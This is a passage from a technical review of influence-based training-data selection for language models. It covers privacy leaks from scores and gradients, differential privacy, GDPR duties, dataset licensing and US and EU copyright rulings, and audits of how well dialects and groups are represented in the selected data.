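Private training may lose less than these results suggest, because the researchers used the same learning rate and number of passes for both kinds of training. Szep and colleagues found that private training often needs larger batches, higher learning rates and more passes. With adjusted settings, their Llama-3.2-1B lost only about two points on the follow-up plans. But the protection was also weaker, as the next table shows. It gives the number of patient names that each model completed from the preceding text and the name's first letter.

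| Training | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 25 | 83 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46 | 48 |
| Differential privacy | 27 | 50 |
| Unlearning | 29 | 51 |
| Preference training | 31 | 3 |

Unlearning is extra training that makes the model less likely to produce certain names. Preference training teaches the model to favour text with the personal details masked. This worked far better than the other methods on the larger model, but each of the larger model's results comes from a single run. The results for the fine-tuned smaller model are averages over several runs.

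Differential privacy can also make a model less fair, because it prevents the model from relying heavily on a few examples, and the data may contain only a few examples about a small group. Islam and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, to detect toxic comments. With private training, it became worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones when they mentioned particular genders or races. On one dataset, the share of all toxic comments that it caught fell from 62% to 37% under the strictest privacy setting. Private training could likewise reduce the benefit of including a rare dialect in the subset.

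#### In selection

Private training protects the people in the selected subset but not those in the target set, whose records have already shaped the selection. To protect the target set, Wahdany and colleagues added noise during scoring, to the average target gradient for TRAK and to each similarity for the nearest-neighbour method. The table shows the share of target images that an observer with access to the scores could identify, again with a 1% false-alarm rate.

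| ε | Nearest neighbour | TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 98.4% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 100% |
| 100 | 5.4% | 33.2% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 1.3% |

At an ε of 10, the test did barely better than guessing. The table doesn't show whether the noisy scores would still select useful training data, and the researchers leave a full study of the noise's drawbacks to future work.

For a target set as small as those in LESS, they probably would not. In the TRAK version, the noise in each entry of the average gradient has a standard deviation of

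σ = (2C / Mε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

where M is the number of target examples and C is the maximum length of a gradient. Suppose C is 1, ε is 10, δ is 0.00001, and the developer scales the pool gradients to length 1 as well. Scores then lie between −1 and 1, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of about 0.97/M. For 1,000 target examples that is 0.001, which would hardly matter. For the five examples in an MMLU subtask it is 0.19. For a single TyDiQA example it is 0.97, almost as large as the highest possible score, and the selection would be close to random. This approach is therefore realistic only for target sets with hundreds or thousands of records.

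### Records that the developer rejected

A person may want to keep private whether a developer ever had their record, as well as whether a model was trained on it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoLA* that being in a candidate pool can reveal that someone took part in HIV screening or applied for welfare.

Researchers tested whether an observer could distinguish records that a developer had considered, including rejected ones, from records the developer had never held. In the main experiment, they trained image classifiers on subsets, each chosen by one of nine methods. The observer knew which method was used and what share of the data that method kept.

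| Share of data kept | AUC for records considered | AUC for records used in training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 80% | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Standard membership tests scored between 0.51 and 0.62 for the records considered, so a developer who ran only those tests might wrongly conclude that rejected records were safe. The new test was weakest when the developer kept the smallest share of records. LESS usually keeps 5%, which may make rejected records harder to detect, but the experiment did not test a share that small.

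The evidence on language models is thinner. The AUC for records considered for selection exceeded 0.80 with Pythia-160M, but the selection method there was the removal of near-duplicate texts, not influence. The test also relied on how the texts clustered by meaning, not on the trained model's output, so it may have picked up differences between the two collections of text. Zhang and colleagues warn that the result of a membership test is not evidence of a leak if a classifier can separate the groups from the text alone.

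### Stored gradients as personal data

A developer might delete the original records but keep their LESS gradients, which look nothing like text, for future projects. Each gradient comes from one record, so anyone who had a copy of that record, the saved states and the random matrix could compute the gradient again and look for a match.

Attacks in related settings suggest that influence scores and gradients could expose personal data. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations of a model's output, and describes explanation reports as sensitive derived data. In one of those studies, influence scores helped determine whether a record had been in the training data. The review leaves out a related group of attacks, which reconstruct training examples from the gradients that computers exchange when they train a model together. The compression in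 LESS discards most of the information in each gradient and should make reconstruction much harder. Until someone tests this, the safest course is to protect the gradients of a personal record as carefully as the record itself.

### Privacy review

#### Finding and removing personal details

Software can find email addresses and most phone numbers by their format. Names are harder to find because they follow no fixed pattern. For the discharge summaries, Szep and colleagues combined pattern matching, a language model and manual checks.

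The timing of filtering matters more for personal data than for toxic text. Skipping flagged examples during ranking is too late to keep personal records out of the warm-up run and the gradient store, so the developer should clean the pool before computing any gradients.

In a small target set, a person can replace every real name, date and number with an invented one. This prevents those details from leaking, but it doesn't make the records anonymous. A rare illness and an unusual course of treatment may still identify a patient, and someone who has the original record may recognise the edited one. Writing new examples from scratch is safer. Noor and colleagues' results also support removing duplicates from the pool.

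#### Lawful basis and purpose

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any operation on personal data, including storage and analysis. It therefore covers using patients' letters to score a public pool, even if the final model never trains on them. The developer needs a lawful basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, and health data requires a further justification. A hospital that collected letters to treat patients can't assume it may also use them to build a model.

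The same question arises when a developer reuses a gradient store for new target sets, because the GDPR requires a specific purpose for processing personal data and limits how long an organisation may keep it. A developer should decide in advance which projects the store is for and when to delete it.

#### Deletion requests

The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. Deleting someone's record from the pool may leave traces elsewhere:

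| Where the record was | What else may contain traces of it |
|---|---|
| Pool | Its stored gradients and scores |
| Warm-up data | The saved states, and every gradient computed with them |
| Target set | The scores of all pool examples, and the choice of subset |
| Selected subset | The final model |

The first case is simple if the developer has tracked which gradients belong to which record. The others could require repeating the warm-up, the scoring or the final training. Target records are easy to overlook because they don't appear in any list of training data.

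Unlearning might avoid full retraining, but the results above only weakly support using it here. Szep and colleagues applied it to one group of names and tested the model on others, so they measured whether the model became less likely to reveal personal data in general, not whether unlearning removed a particular person's data.

#### Access to scores

Since scores can reveal the target set, a developer should give access to them only to people who may also see the target records. Publishing only the list of selected examples can also expose the target set, as it did for many target images in experiments by Wahdany and colleagues. Publishing audit results calls for the same caution. Oksuz and colleagues write that limiting the number of queries to a system doesn't help once a report has been shared or stolen.

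#### European guidance on AI models

In Opinion 28/2024, its main guidance on AI models, issued in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through queries, is insignificant, given all the means people are reasonably likely to use. The Board expects developers to document their safeguards and test them, including against membership inference and the reproduction of training data.

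The opinion also covers legitimate interest as a lawful basis. The developer has to identify the interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh it against the rights and reasonable expectations of the people concerned. If a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, later use of the model may also be unlawful unless the model is anonymous. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would affect AI development, so developers should check which rules are in force.

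The Board wrote mainly about training data and did not discuss records used only to select that data. A cautious developer would apply the same test to those records, and would check the scores, the selected subset and the stored gradients as well as the model.

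## Copyrighted and restrictively licensed examples

An example in the pool may be copyrighted or restrictively licensed even if it contains no personal details. LESS computes influence scores from gradients, which depend only on the text and the model, so the scores don't reflect who owns an example or how it is licensed. If a pool held two copies of the same short story, one included with the author's permission and one taken from a pirate site, both would get the same score.

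### How a target set can favour protected text

A developer who wants a model to write like a journalist would probably fill the target set with news stories. The pool examples whose gradients are most similar to those of the target stories may well be other news stories, many of them under copyright. The same could happen with fiction, textbooks or code.

Restrictive licences are also more common for some kinds of text than for others. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced the licences of 1,858 datasets used for instruction tuning and similar training. Datasets limited to non-commercial or academic use had more creative writing, brainstorming, explanation and logic problems, and much longer responses. Datasets that allowed commercial use had more translation, classification and short answers. A target set of long, creative answers could therefore steer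 selection towards restricted datasets without the developer noticing.

In the LESS experiments, selection changed the mix of licences on a small scale. As described earlier, LESS strongly favoured Dolly for TyDiQA. Databricks released Dolly under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA 3.0, which requires users to credit the source and share any adaptation under the same terms, so the selected subset had a larger share of data with these conditions than the pool did. Dolly was probably a good match because of its passages, which come largely from Wikipedia, so the most useful examples were also the ones containing other people's text.

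That example concerns licence conditions, not unlawful copying. None of the studies discussed here compared how much protected text targeted and random subsets contained, or how much of it the resulting models reproduced word for word. Researchers could make both comparisons by labelling every pool example with its source and licence before selection, then testing the trained models for long exact matches with the protected examples.

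Such a test should distinguish text in the instruction from text in the response, because the loss covers only the response. A model trained to summarise a news article doesn't learn to predict the article. But some tasks in FLAN V2 are reversed, so the model has to write the article from the summary and is trained to reproduce the journalist's words.

### Copyright, licences and contracts

Copyright automatically gives the writer of an original text the exclusive right to copy and adapt it. A licence is the owner's permission for others to do some of those things, usually with conditions. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) explains that terms of service are a contract between a platform and its users. A developer can comply with one of these and breach another.

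OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models. A researcher who generates a dataset with ChatGPT has agreed to those terms, but a developer who later downloads the dataset may not have, and Mahari and colleagues consider it unclear whether the terms bind that developer. It is also uncertain whether OpenAI has any copyright in the output, so using the output could breach the contract without infringing copyright.

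A single training example can have several rights holders. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, has over 100,000 questions that paid workers wrote about passages from more than 500 Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia's contributors hold the rights to the passages, while SQuAD's creators may hold rights to the questions and to the dataset as a whole. Anyone who repackages SQuAD in a larger collection may add another licence.

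### The licences behind the LESS pool

Xia and colleagues used a pool that people wrote or annotated, which makes its licences simpler than those of many newer pools. They still vary:

| Part of the pool | Examples | Origin | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN V2 | 100,000 | Older language-processing datasets | Apache 2.0 for Google's code, separate terms for each dataset |
| Written-out reasoning | 100,000 | Older datasets with explanations added | Separate terms for each dataset, such as MIT for GSM8K |
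| Dolly | 15,011 | Databricks employees, with Wikipedia passages | CC BY-SA 3.0 |
| OpenAssistant | 55,668 | Volunteers | Apache 2.0 |

Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive licences, which allow almost any use as long as the user keeps the licence text and copyright notices. For Dolly and OpenAssistant, a developer can start with a single licence. FLAN V2 is harder because the full collection contains 450 datasets, by Mahari and colleagues' count. One consists of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles with their summaries. The Apache licence covers the code Google used to assemble the collection, but Google can't grant rights that belong to the news publishers.

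Newer pools often add text written by AI models. Tulu V2, the pool Nayak and colleagues used in their experiments, includes users' conversations with ChatGPT and answers from GPT-4. A developer using it would have to consider OpenAI's terms as well as the datasets' licences.

### Missing and wrong licence labels

Developers usually learn a dataset's licence from the label on the site that hosts it. To test whether these labels are reliable, Mahari and colleagues searched for the licence that the creators of each dataset in 44 popular collections had chosen, and compared it with the labels on three sites. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, shows how often a label allowing commercial use agreed with the creators' licence.

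| Site | Datasets without a licence label | Labels in the right category | Commercial labels confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 67% (349 of 519) |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 38% (176 of 462) |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 89% (313 of 351) |

The middle column counts a missing label as correct if the researchers couldn't find a licence either. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI datasets, 462 datasets had a label that allowed commercial use. The researchers found no data licence for 164 of them and found that 122 were limited to non-commercial or academic use. They suggest that people who upload datasets often mistake the code's licence for the data's, which would be easy to do with FLAN V2.

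The researchers also report that GitHub labelled 29% of datasets too permissively, Hugging Face 27% and Papers with Code 16%. These figures include restricted datasets with no label. Labels that wrongly allowed commercial use were less common, at about 9%, 15% and 2%. The researchers could not find a licence for 31% of datasets, even after the manual search.

In the 2024 update, Longpre and colleagues extended the audit to 3,717 text datasets, along with speech and video. Only 25% of the text datasets had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% of the text tokens were in datasets with at least one source that had a non-commercial restriction, often from the terms of the AI model that generated part of the data. The 99.8% figure exaggerates the problem for a typical example, because it weights datasets by size and appears to count a whole dataset as restricted if one of its sources is. Even so,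 a developer who reads only the dataset's own licence will miss most of the restrictions.

Licence labels also change as data passes into models and products. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains, each linking a dataset to a model trained on it and an application using that model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Where all three had one, permissive terms lasted from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while share-alike terms like Dolly's lasted 4.7%.

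The researchers call this licence laundering, but their figures count changes in licence labels, which are not necessarily breaches of law. Lawyers disagree about whether a trained model is an adaptation of its training data. If it isn't, a model trained on Dolly may not have to carry Dolly's licence. The chains include only models whose makers declared their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

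### Court rulings in the United States

US law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much was copied and the effect on the original's market. They have not settled how fair use applies to AI training, as Williams (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Under this ruling, a developer who leaves a pirated text out of the selected subset may still be liable, because the developer has already copied it into the pool and may have used it in the warm-up run.

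Another federal judge ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* the same week, largely because the authors who sued produced too little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that both decisions depend on the facts before the courts.

The facts of *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* are closer to instruction tuning. In September 2026, the Third Circuit Court of Appeals ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that built an AI search engine for lawyers. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appeals court ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

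According to the opinion by Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross to use as training data. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled by how well they answered the question. Court opinions are free to copy, but the writers based many of the questions on headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points written by editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. The lower court had found that Ross infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

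The appeals court agreed that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair, because Ross used them for a very similar purpose and aimed to compete directly with Westlaw. The court ruled this way even though Ross never showed the headnotes to its users. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the court called the use "minimally transformative at best".

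An instruction dataset is closer to Ross's memos than to a library of novels, because it also pairs questions with suitable answers. Targeted selection might also weaken a fair-use defence. If a developer selects a publisher's legal summaries because they improve a model's legal research, the scores are a written record that the text served much the same purpose for both companies. No court has considered this argument. The ruling also has limits, because Ross's system retrieved existing passages rather than generating text, and a general chatbot may not compete with its sources so directly.

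Mahari and colleagues argued in 2023 that a developer who ignores an instruction dataset's licence has a weaker claim to fair use than one who trains on a novel. Training gives the novel a new purpose, whereas people create instruction datasets specifically for training.

Interest groups disagree about *Ross*. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's handling of fair use and of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by the technology industry's trade group CCIA, looks instead to the combined lawsuits against OpenAI, which it calls the most important opportunity to resolve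 the question.

In a May 2025 report, which is influential but does not bind courts, the US Copyright Office concluded that some training uses may be fair and others not. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, note that the Office stressed whether the new work competes with the original and whether training retains copies of protected material. Both questions are relevant to a narrow subset, because its examples may come from the market the model will enter and the model may train on them many times.

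### European rules

The European Union has no general fair-use rule, but a 2019 directive lets developers copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access and the owner has not reserved that right. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies and that this exception did not cover them. A developer may therefore be allowed to analyse a text but still be liable if the model can reproduce it.

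The EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including a way to identify and respect owners' reservations of rights. They must publish a summary of the content used in training, following a template from the European Commission. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2027 to meet them for models already on the market. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission's power to fine companies for breaches begins in August 2026.

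The Act's summary of training content covers fine-tuning data as well as pretraining data, but it has to name only the main datasets and sources, not individual works. A company could therefore name FLAN V2 without revealing that its selected subset came mostly from the news articles. The Act refers to content used for training, so a target set used only for scoring probably falls outside the summary, though the wording does not address this case.

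Many developers who fine-tune an existing model will not have these duties. According to the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training on 13,500 selected examples would use far less. Ordinary copyright law still applies to these developers.

### A licensing review

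A developer can review the pool one dataset at a time, starting with the largest. The news summaries in FLAN V2 show what each step involves.

1. **Identify the source.** Record where the text in each dataset came from. Here it came from the websites of CNN and the *Daily Mail*, not from Google.
2. **Find the original licence.** Look for a licence that the creators applied to the data, ignoring any that covers only the code. Save the licence text and the copyright notice.
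3. **Trace the chain.** List everyone who repackaged, annotated or added to the data, including any AI model that wrote part of it. Check whether each licence or contract was compatible with the ones before it.
4. **Compare the permitted use with the planned one.** Where several licences apply, follow the strictest. A research project might use data that a commercial product can't, and share-alike terms may affect how the developer can release the model.
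5. **Record the credit that each licence requires.** Store it with each example so that it remains attached after selection.
6. **Exclude unsuitable data before scoring.** As with personal data, removing it later would leave traces in the warm-up run and the stored gradients.

The target set needs the same review, because the developer copies and analyses those examples too.

Even data that looks safe often lacks the notices a developer needs to pass on. Jewitt and colleagues found that 96.5% of datasets labelled with one of three common permissive licences did not include the licence text, and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. The creators may have intended to allow free use, but a developer can't pass on a notice that doesn't exist, so it is worth asking the creators to add one.

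Datasets with no licence are harder to judge. Mahari and colleagues argue that developers can often treat these datasets as open to commercial use, because the datasets' creators have imposed no conditions. Jewitt and colleagues point out that without a licence, the owner keeps all rights by default. The second view fits copyright law better, since releasing data without a licence does not give others permission to use it. A developer who uses such data anyway is relying on fair use or a similar exception.

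In the 2023 audit, 23% of datasets were limited to non-commercial or academic use and 31% had no licence, so a company that rejected both groups would lose 54% of the datasets. More than 35% of the datasets in Turkic, Japonic and Sino-Tibetan languages did not allow commercial use, while 78% of code datasets did. A licence filter can therefore make the pool less balanced before selection begins, and a developer may need to buy or commission data in the languages most affected.

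### Could influence scores decide who gets paid?

A developer might use influence scores to divide money among rights holders. In the version of TracIn that records every training step, the influences of all examples add up to the total fall in the test loss, so the developer could pay each owner according to their examples' share of that total. LESS scores don't add up in this way, because LESS uses cosine similarity, which discards the size of each gradient.

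Copies also distort payments based on influence. If one writer's text has an influence of 0.03 and another's has 0.01, the first writer gets 75% of the money. If someone else uploads a copy of the first text, it also scores about 0.03, so the copier and the original writer each get about 43% and the second writer gets about 14%. Measuring influence by deletion would not help, because deleting either copy leaves the other in the data, so both would earn close to zero. Any fair scheme would first have to establish who owns each text, which is what a licensing review does.

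Payments would also depend on technical choices unrelated to the writers. As described earlier, LESS can select quite different examples after a different warm-up run, and *LESSER* and LESS select few of the same examples. Many writers would therefore earn money under one run or method but not another. Adding up the scores for a whole publisher or dataset over several runs might give steadier results, but this would need testing.

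The developer also chooses the target set. A novelist whose books improved a model's storytelling would earn little if the target set contained only maths problems. A payment scheme would need a target set that both sides agreed on, and checks to stop either side from manipulating the scheme.

Even accurate influence scores would not settle copyright claims, because they measure how useful an example is to the model, while copyright protects original expression. In *Ross*, the passages from court opinions may have taught the search engine as much as the headnotes did, but no one could claim payment for them. A developer can also infringe the copyright in a pirated book that has no influence on the model. The *Bartz* settlement likewise pays roughly $3,000 per book, regardless of how much each book helped the model.

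Credit is simpler to decide, because most of the licences that Mahari and colleagues recorded require attribution regardless of how useful the data was. A developer should therefore credit every source whose licence requires it, including those with low influence scores. The scores might still help to divide a bonus paid under a voluntary agreement, on top of a fixed fee for using the text. They are too unstable to determine the whole payment, and they can't replace permission.

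## Auditing the selected subset before training

A selected subset can pass the toxicity, privacy and licensing reviews and still leave out most of the text written in a dialect. A coverage audit compares who and what the pool, the target set and the subset represent. The developer runs it after selection and before the final training run, when the subset is still easy to change.

In a hypothetical case, a dialect accounts for 20% of both a pool of 270,000 examples and the target set. The method selects 13,500 examples, of which 405, or 3%, are in the dialect. A proportional subset would have 2,700 dialect examples, so the coverage ratio is 405/2,700 = 0.15.

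Chance can't explain a gap this large. Among random subsets of the same size, 95% would contain between about 2,610 and 2,790 dialect examples. The method selected 0.75% of the pool's dialect examples and 6.1% of the others, so it was eight times as likely to select an example outside the dialect.

The pool and the target set agree here, but often they won't. If the dialect made up 20% of the pool, 5% of the target set and 5% of the subset, the ratio would be 1 against the target set and 0.25 against the pool. The selection would have matched the target set's share of dialect text but passed over most of the dialect text available. To judge whether 5% is enough, the developer also needs an estimate of how many of the model's users write in the dialect.

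### What else to count

The same comparison works for any attribute the developer can label. The next table continues the invented case but omits the target set's source and licence, which don't affect these two comparisons.

| Attribute | Pool | Target set | Subset | Subset ÷ pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the dialect | 20% | 20% | 3% | 0.15 |
| In Spanish | 6% | 10% | 8% | 1.3 |
| About health | 8% | 10% | 9% | 1.1 |
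| Response under 20 tokens | 12% | 15% | 48% | 4.0 |
| From the largest source | 37% | – | 55% | 1.5 |
| Under a share-alike licence | 6% | – | 24% | 4.0 |

A ratio far from 1 is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault. Short responses, for example, may suit a tool that answers yes or no. The developer should also count combinations of categories. If 380 of the 405 dialect examples were about sport, the model would get almost no practice with health questions in the dialect, even though the row for health looks fine.

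Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) carried out an audit of this kind for length in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. Their pool had 155,577 pairs of chatbot responses, each labelled with the response a user preferred. They scored the pairs against a target set of science, maths and coding comparisons, then counted how often the preferred response was the shorter one. It was shorter in 40.3% of the pool and 39.9% of a random tenth.

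| Method | Shorter preferred, 10% kept | Shorter preferred, 90% kept | Test loss, 10% kept | Test loss, 90% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 80.6% | 41.7% | 1.739 | 0.643 |
| Influence functions | 57.2% | 41.3% | 1.764 | 0.627 |
| TRAK | 45.3% | 40.1% | 1.023 | 0.619 |

A simple count thus revealed a large skew before any training on the subset, and the random tenth shows that small size alone didn't cause it. Driss and colleagues acknowledge that the audit doesn't explain the high losses. Influence functions produced much less skew than TracIn but a slightly higher loss. The researchers also repeated the kept pairs until each run was as long as one on the full pool, so overfitting may have contributed to the losses. The data is for training reward models, and each result comes from one run.

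### How well the subset serves each target example

Labels can't show whether the subset helps with every part of the target task. For each target example, the developer can rank the pool by influence on that example, take the top 1% (2,700 examples here) and count how many are in the subset. A random 5% subset would contain about 135 of them. Using ranks avoids the differences in scale that BIDS corrects by standardising.

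Suppose the target set has 100 examples and the count falls below 135 for 16 of them, 15 of which are in the dialect. The method has passed over dialect matches that were available in the pool. A high count is less informative, because every target example has a top 1% even when nothing in the pool is relevant to it. Reading a few of the top-ranked examples would show whether they are relevant.

### Changing the target set

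To find the cause of a gap, the developer can change the target set and select again, keeping the pool, saved model states, selection rule and budget the same. In the invented case, the developer might raise the dialect's share of the target set from 20% to 50%. If the dialect's share of the subset then rises from 3% to 30%, a different target set can close much of the gap. If it rises only to 4%, the cause is probably the scores, the selection rule or the pool's dialect examples.

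As in the dialect experiment proposed earlier, the developer should also build several target sets that keep the dialect at 20% but use different questions. If the dialect's share of the selected subset ranges from 2% to 6% across these sets, a change from 3% to 4% could come from the choice of questions alone.

This test takes little time with LESS once the pool is prepared. In measurements by Yang and colleagues with Llama-3.2-3B, preparing a pool took about 46 hours on one processor, but each further target set took nine minutes. TACS is faster for a single selection but much slower to test in this way, because each target set requires a new warm-up and another scoring of the pool, which took almost seven hours in total.

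Reusing the saved states isolates the effect of the target set, but only for that warm-up run. Different warm-up data can change most of the top choices, so a finding that holds for only one run is weak evidence about the target set. A developer should therefore repeat the test with at least one more warm-up run, each of which takes about 46 hours.

When the target set is small, auditors can also practically leave out one target example at a time and rerun the selection. An example whose removal changes thousands of selections deserves the closest reading.

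### Comparing with random subsets

A developer can also use the random-subset and no-training baselines described earlier to detect harm to particular groups, by testing each model separately for each group. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Standard English | Dialect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55% | 51% | 4 points |
| Trained on a random subset | 60% | 56% | 4 points |
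| Trained on the selected subset | 64% | 53% | 11 points |

The middle row shows that random data would have served dialect speakers better and that selection widened the gap. A developer who compared only the first and last rows would miss this, because results improve for everyone between those two rows.

Detecting a small difference requires a large test set. With 500 questions in each dialect, the margin of error on the three-point loss would be up to about six points, and with 5,000 it would be about two. To allow for variation between runs, Nayak and colleagues drew three random subsets and trained a model on each.

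Sometimes a random subset of the same size trains a better model, which leaves no reason to use targeted selection. In *Aligning the Query Space*, Mistral-7B scored 31.8 on GSM8K after training on 2.5% of the GSM8K training data chosen by LESS, and 37.8 after training on a random 2.5%. At 20%, LESS was slightly ahead.

*SCAR* (2024) presents a method for selecting responses with a consistent style and compares the resulting models by demographic and occupational group. One measure is how differently a model's responses portray different groups, where lower is fairer. A model trained on all the human-written data scored 1.03, and one trained on 1,000 selected examples scored 2.33. *SCAR* calls these scores comparable, though the second is more than twice the first. Models trained on eight subsets of the human-written data scored between 0.80 and 2.42, so training on a small subset doesn't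 necessarily make a model less fair. Repeated runs would show how much of this range is noise.

### The order of checks

The checks work best in the following order, because some problems are hard to undo later.

1. **Review rights and privacy in the pool.** Remove unsuitable records before the warm-up run, for the reasons given earlier.
2. **Review the target set's origin.** Record who wrote the examples, for what purpose and in which languages and dialects, then read them all if the set is small. It needs its own rights and privacy review.
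3. **Score the pool and select a subset.** Save the settings and the full ranking, which the later checks need.
4. **Audit the subset.** Set the acceptable ratios beforehand, so that a disappointing result doesn't lead to a looser standard. Check for toxic text here as well, and change the target set if the cause of a gap is unclear.
5. **Evaluate after training.** Compare the model with the original and with models trained on random subsets, by group and on unsafe requests.

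#### Refilling the subset

Removing examples at the fourth step changes the subset's coverage, so the audit has to be repeated. Suppose a toxicity filter flags 700 of the 13,500 examples in the invented case, and 300 of these are in the dialect because such filters often misjudge dialects. Removing the flagged examples leaves 105 in the dialect.

The developer then adds the next 700 examples in the ranking. If 2% of these are in the dialect, the number of dialect examples rises to 119 and the coverage ratio falls from 0.15 to 0.04. The new examples haven't been filtered yet. If the filter flags 5% of them, the developer needs 35 more replacements, and perhaps two more after those 35 are filtered.

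One remedy is to have a person read the flagged dialect examples, keep those that were wrongly flagged, and replace each toxic one with the next-ranked example in the same dialect. This works only for selection rules that rank examples independently. With BIDS or a redundancy penalty, the developer should remove the flagged examples from the pool and run the selection again.

### Missing labels and misleading counts

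Few instruction datasets record who wrote each example, so an audit must often infer the writer's group from the text. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) describes software that searches for grammatical features of African American English and Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. In the preference data (pairs of responses, one marked as better) released with three open models, the software found these features in 0.64% to 0.81% of prompts. These figures are too high because the software often flags text that isn't dialect. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the estimated share of African American English was about 0.12%.

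If 0.12% of a pool of 270,000 examples were in the dialect, the pool would have 324 such examples, and a random 5% subset would have about 16. An audit could detect a complete absence of the dialect from a selected subset of that size, but could hardly tell a modest shortfall from chance.

Classifier errors can also make the gap for a common dialect look smaller. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of the dialect examples in the invented case and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would count 52,920 in the pool and about 626 in the subset, for a ratio of 0.24 instead of 0.15. Wrong flags make up a larger part of the subset's count than of the pool's because a smaller share of the subset is in the dialect. The developer could correct the estimate by checking a random sample by hand, including examples that the classifier didn't flag.

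Tests of the trained model have similar problems. According to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), one widely used test set consists of tweets that researchers classified as African American English from their vocabulary and location. Paid workers then rewrote the tweets in standard English, following instructions that also changed the vocabulary and formality. A model that treats the two versions differently may therefore be reacting to formality rather than dialect. Also, people write tweets for other people rather than for chatbots.

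Labels for ethnicity, religion or health are themselves sensitive, and inferring them for each example creates new personal data. *AboutMe* (2024) is less intrusive because it uses what website authors say about themselves on their own pages. Instruction datasets rarely contain such self-descriptions, but a developer who commissions examples can ask writers to provide them voluntarily, then report only the totals.

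Grouping examples automatically by meaning requires no labels, but the resulting clusters tend to follow topics. A subset could therefore match the pool's shares of cookery, law and medicine exactly and still contain no dialect. Text about a group also differs from text by its members. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) treats these as separate kinds of coverage, both necessary but not sufficient for fairness.

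#### When a better audit doesn't mean a better model

*When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (Ha, Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) compares audit results with results after training. It uses five methods, each selecting 64 AI-written examples for classifying news topics or sentiment in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. The table shows three of the methods, and its last column gives accuracy averaged over the classes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

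| Selection method | Labels judged correct | Examples failing the audit's limits | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 64 examples | 77% | 49% | 0.167 |
| Highest rated by an AI model | 89% | 25% | 0.202 |
| Researchers' audit-based method | 90% | 16% | 0.163 |

The method with the most correct labels did no better than taking the first 64 examples. The rank correlation between label correctness and final score, calculated within each combination of task and language, averaged 0.04. However, all the scores were very low, and in three of the eight combinations nearly every method gave the same result. In the other five, the correlation was 0.50. The audit also measured example quality but not group coverage. The study therefore supports testing the trained model in addition to the audit rather than instead of it, and Ha and colleagues recommend doing this on the same subsets.

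### Methods that build coverage into selection

*MIRA* replaces a single quality standard with separate ones for different kinds of source. Its main experiment sorts 21 sources of programming data into five groups by content. An AI model proposes criteria for judging samples from each group, and a fixed set of these becomes the group's rubric. Smaller models learn to apply the rubrics to the whole corpus. For each source, the method ignores criteria on which a smaller model often disagrees with the larger one.

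The last step resembles a quota because each group can have its own cut-off. A single cut-off first removes sources with generally lower scores, along with the abilities they teach. The table gives average scores on programming tests after training on half of the corpus.

| Selection | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random within each source | 63.2 |
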